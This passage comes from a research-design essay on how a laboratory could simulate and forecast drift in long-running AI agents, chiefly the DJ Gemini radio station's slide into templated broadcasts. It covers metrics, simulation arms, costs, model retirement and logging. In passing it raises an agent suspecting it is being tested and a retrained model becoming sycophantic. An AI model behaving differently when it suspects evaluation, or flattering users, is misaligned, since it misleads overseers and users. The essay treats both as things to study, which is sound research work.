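The main outcome is the share of broadcasts that are templated. Andon Labs reports that by February, DJ Gemini was rotating through eight show names tied to the time of day, such as "The System Pulse" at 4 am, with the same paragraph structure each time. Nobody could have guessed those names in December, so the definition of "templated" has to work for any template. One option is to remove song titles, artists' names and times from each announcement, then call it templated if at least half of its four-word sequences also occur in a random sample of 500 announcements from the previous seven days. The sample size has to stay fixed, because a larger sample would offer more chances of a match.

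Vocabulary diversity is the number of different words in 5,000 words drawn at random from a day's announcements. Dividing the day's count of different words by its total word count would be misleading, since that ratio falls whenever the DJ talks more.

The tool log gives the number of searches per day. A fall in searches could help explain the template, because a DJ that stops looking things up has less new material. The search count is also the closest thing to a blind test in the study, because no daily count seems to be public, while anyone who has read about the station knows that it became repetitive.

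### Setting the clock

A radio agent spends much of its day waiting for songs to end, and a simulation can skip the wait. To map simulated time to real time, the laboratory would count the station's calls to the model from 17 to 30 December and use the daily average as the length of a simulated day. If the average were 450 calls, the simulated clock would reach midnight every 450 calls.

If the real DJ became more active in January, the simulated calendar would fall behind. The laboratory shouldn't use January's log to correct this, because January is part of the test. It could plan from the start to report results by number of calls as well as by date.

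The laboratory can check the simulation against the DJ's behaviour in late December. If simulated DJs search twice as often as the real one did in those two weeks, it should fix the simulation before comparing the later months.

The laboratory would then predict all three outcomes for each of the 17 weeks starting on 31 December. For the template, the most important results would be the first week in which more than half of the broadcasts were templated and the average templated share over the last four weeks. The predictions would have to be more accurate than both the no-change baseline and a straight line through the December data.

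### Four arms

| Arm | Starting point | News and search results | The DJ's history | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented world | 17 December | A language model writes them | Builds up | 20 |
| Replay | 17 December | Real pages from the simulated date | Builds up | 20 |
| Forks | 31 December, 21 January, 11 February or 4 March | Real pages from the simulated date | Builds up from the real history | 5 from each date |
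| Wiped history | 17 December | Real pages from the simulated date | Returns to its 17 December state every night | 20 |

Every run starting on 17 December would begin with the station's real notes, schedule, recent broadcasts, music library and bank balance. DJ Gemini had already been on air for a week with Gemini 3 Pro when Gemini 3 Flash took over, and a run that started with an empty memory would leave out that history.

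The replay arm needs a search engine limited to pages that existed on the simulated date. It can't just return the search results in the log, because the simulated DJ will search for things the real DJ didn't. Replaying only the logged results would also push the simulated DJ to search less in any month when the real DJ searched less, because the log would contain fewer results for that month.

A language model would play the listeners in every arm, since real callers were responding to the real DJ. The station probably had few listeners before Andon Labs wrote about it in May 2026, so simulating them should cause less error than simulating customers in a shop would.

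Each fork would run for eight simulated weeks, with the latest ending on 28 April. The forks would show when the template became hard to escape. If forks from 31 December often avoided it but forks from 21 January always kept it, the history from those three weeks would be enough to sustain it.

In the wiped-history arm, the laboratory would restore the notes, recent broadcasts and schedule every simulated night, while the date, money and music library continued from the previous day. The schedule is included because it probably contains the show names, which could bring back the template even if the notes were blank. A DJ whose notes end in December when its clock shows March may also suspect a test, so the laboratory should re-date the notes to end the day before the current simulated date.

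Twenty runs per arm are enough to detect only large differences. If 20 per cent of runs became templated in one arm and 65 per cent in another, the study would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### What the results would mean

The best result for compressed experiments would be for the invented-world and replay runs to become templated at about the same time as the real station, while the wiped runs stayed varied. The replay and wiped runs have the same model and news, so the difference between them would come from the DJ's accumulated history.

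| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the replay runs and the forks match the record | Real news matters, and an experiment with invented news would have missed the drift |
| Only the invented-world runs match | They match for the wrong reason |
| All runs, including the wiped ones, are templated from the first days | The style comes from the model or the prompt and doesn't need months to develop |
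| The wiped runs become templated only in January | Something in the news or on the calendar causes it |
| No run from 17 December becomes templated, but the later forks stay templated | An unrecorded change or a rare accident started the template, and the DJ's history kept it going |
| The forks from February and March lose the template | The simulation lacks something that sustained it at the real station |
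| Some replay runs become templated and others never do | The real station took one of several possible courses, so the best forecast is a probability |

A match that appears only in the invented-world arm would be the easiest result to misread. A language model that writes news every day for months may keep producing similar stories, and a DJ that reads monotonous news could become monotonous too. A laboratory that ran only this arm would report a success, even though the real DJ read real news and must have become repetitive for some other reason. To check for this problem, the laboratory could measure the vocabulary diversity of the invented news and repeat a few runs with more varied stories.

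The replay arm could also match for the wrong reason, because its listeners are still simulated. If they praise every catchphrase, the DJ may repeat catchphrases to please them. A few replays without any callers would test this.

Predicting three outcomes makes a lucky match less likely. Suppose the simulated DJ and the real one became templated on the same date, but the simulated one was still searching 40 times a day while the real one had almost stopped. They would probably have become repetitive in different ways.

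### Cost

DJ Gemini used its catchphrase 229 times a day in mid-January. If it made about one announcement per use and kept that pace throughout, a full run would contain about 30,000 announcements. Suppose each announcement takes two calls to the model, each with a 30,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply. Google lists Gemini 3 Flash at $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, so a full run would cost about $1,000 and all four arms about $69,000. If nine tenths of each prompt repeated earlier text and qualified for the cheaper cached rate, the total would fall to about $18,000, before any storage fees. The models that play the listeners and write the invented news would add to the cost.

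At five seconds per call, a full run would take three and a half days, about 38 times faster than the real station. The laboratory could run many copies at once.

### Getting the same model

Gemini 3 Flash still seems to be available. Google released it as a preview on 17 December 2025 (Google, 2026), the day DJ Gemini switched to it. Google's release notes do not list it as retired, and neither do the later notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which run to 3 December 2026.

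Gemini 3 Flash Preview could be retired at short notice. When a developer, Vu_Thanh_Tung, asked on Google's forum how long the model would last (*Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*), the reply was that it had no shutdown date and that Google announces the retirement of preview models at least two weeks ahead. Two weeks would be enough for the runs, but only if the laboratory already had its software and the logs ready.

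According to the same reply, requests for a retired model fail, which would be obvious. But Google has sometimes sent such requests to a newer model instead. Since 9 March 2026, for example, requests for the preview of Gemini 3 Pro, which ran DJ Gemini's first week, have gone to Gemini 3.1 Pro. If this happened halfway through a study, the laboratory could mistake the new model's behaviour for drift. It should record the model version returned with each response and send the same few test prompts every day.

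The model may also have changed under the same name, since Google warns on its price list that preview models can change before they become stable. In July 2026 Google deprecated the settings that control how randomly a model chooses words. If Andon Labs had changed those settings and the service now ignores them, new runs could be more or less repetitive for that reason alone. The laboratory could send 500 prompts from the January log to today's model, then test whether a judge can tell the new replies from the originals.

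If Gemini 3 Flash becomes unavailable, the Claude station's months on Claude Haiku 4.5 would be the obvious substitute. According to *Anthropic models*, a third-party list, Haiku 4.5 is legacy but not retired, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. The list also shows Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 as retired, so outsiders can no longer rerun the first month of Project Vend or the start of its second phase.

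Anthropic could still do so. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Its *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for "ongoing and comparative studies" and says the company hopes to make past models public again. Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available after retirement, but The Decoder reports no similar commitment for later models. Temporary access for approved studies would probably cost much less than keeping every old model open to the public.

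A laboratory that has never used a model may be unable to get access even before the model retires. Google Cloud, which sells businesses access to Gemini models, blocks new access to its stable models one month before they retire.

### Unrecorded changes, graders and private logs

The laboratory would need dated copies of the station's software, prompts and tools to find out what else changed. For example, the DJ may have begun searching the web less often. Google had said it would begin charging for Gemini 3's built-in Google searches on 5 January 2026, and DJ Gemini first used its catchphrase on 6 January. The timing may be a coincidence, and the station may have used a different search tool. But if Andon Labs or the DJ cut back on searches to save money, the DJ would suddenly have had less to talk about. The laboratory could check the search log for a drop and run a few extra replays without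 the cutback to test whether it mattered.

All three main outcomes come from counting, so they don't depend on a grader model. The laboratory should calculate them from the real transcripts too, because Andon Labs may have defined a template differently when it reported that about 99 per cent of sessions followed one.

Other questions do need a grader, such as whether the DJ suspects a simulation or still reports the news accurately. A commercial model might change between the first runs and the last, so the grader should be an open-weight model that the laboratory can keep a copy of. After all the runs have finished, the grader should grade real and simulated transcripts together, in random order and without labels, so that if it is too strict, it will usually be too strict with both. People should also check a sample of the grades, in case the grader treats simulated text differently.

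Andon Labs may not want to hand over business emails or recordings of callers. It could run the laboratory's code on its own computers and release only the daily counts, although an outsider would have to check that the code ran on complete logs. Someone independent should hold all data from 31 December onwards and keep it from the laboratory until the laboratory has submitted its predictions.

### Villages, assistants and retrained models

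In a village, the whole group counts as one run because the agents influence one another. The study would need two versions of the wiped-history arm, one that clears the shared chat but keeps each agent's notes, and one that clears the notes but keeps the chat. Comparing them would show whether drift persists through the chat or the notes.

The AI Village's longest-running problem agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has also become harder to copy. According to Releasebot, Google has redirected requests for that model on its main developer service to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026. Unless AI Digest gets Gemini 2.5 Pro from somewhere else, the Village's own agent also changed models that day while keeping its name. Researchers studying its behaviour in December should first check the Village's change log.

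A memory assistant has many users with separate histories, so its record can contain hundreds of real runs instead of one. Two simulated copies for each of 100 users would be more informative than 20 copies for each of ten, because users differ so much. The laboratory could simulate each user from their first month of messages, continue the simulation to the third month, and ask the simulated and real assistants the same questions. The control would be an assistant with an empty memory.

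For a model that a company retrains on user feedback, a run is a series of training updates, so 20 runs per arm may be practical only with a small model. Real ratings can be replayed only for the first update. After that, the model writes new replies that no user has rated, so a reward model has to predict the ratings. Forks would start from copies of the weights saved after different updates. The control would shuffle the ratings randomly among the replies instead of wiping the history. If the model still became sycophantic, the cause would be something other than what users liked.

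### Registering a forecast for a new deployment

The laboratory could publicly register its plan for the DJ Gemini study before the first run. The dated copy would show whether the laboratory later changed its outcomes or scoring rule. The study would still be a hindcast, because the researchers already know what happened to the station. It would help find faults in the simulation, but a deployment that is just starting would be a better test.

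Suppose Andon Labs started three radio stations with the same current model on 4 January 2027. The laboratory would receive their logs up to 17 January, complete its runs and register its forecast by 24 January. It would then test the forecast only against broadcasts from 25 January onwards. Comparing the three stations would also give some idea of how far real deployments diverge by chance.

The registered file should contain:

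- the probability of each outcome, week by week, and the same figures for the baselines
- the code that calculates and scores the outcomes
- the time mapping
- a rule for interventions, for example that scoring ends on the day the operator replaces the model
- the date on which the laboratory will publish the result, whatever it is

The operator shouldn't read the forecast while the stations are running. If Andon Labs learned that its DJs were likely to become repetitive, it might rewrite their prompt, and an accurate forecast would look wrong. The laboratory could keep the forecast file secret and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would reveal any later change. For a companion app, the forecast might concern harm to users, so an independent person should be able to open it early and warn the operator.

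### What operators would have to log

Some of the necessary records can't be reconstructed later. An operator would have to save, from the first day:

- every prompt and reply in full, with the time, the model version and the settings
- daily copies of the agent's notes, schedule and other files, because the agent may overwrite them
- the complete output of every tool, including web pages as they looked at the time
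- a label on each message from outside that shows whether it responds to something the agent did
- every change to the software, prompts or tools, with its date and reason
- every occasion when a person corrected, restarted or helped the agent
- any periods when the agent or the log stopped working

On the assumptions used for the cost estimate, 133 days of complete prompts would take up only about 7 gigabytes, and much less if the software saved only what had changed since the previous prompt. Operators should ask people at the start whether researchers may study their messages, because callers and customers may be impossible to trace later.
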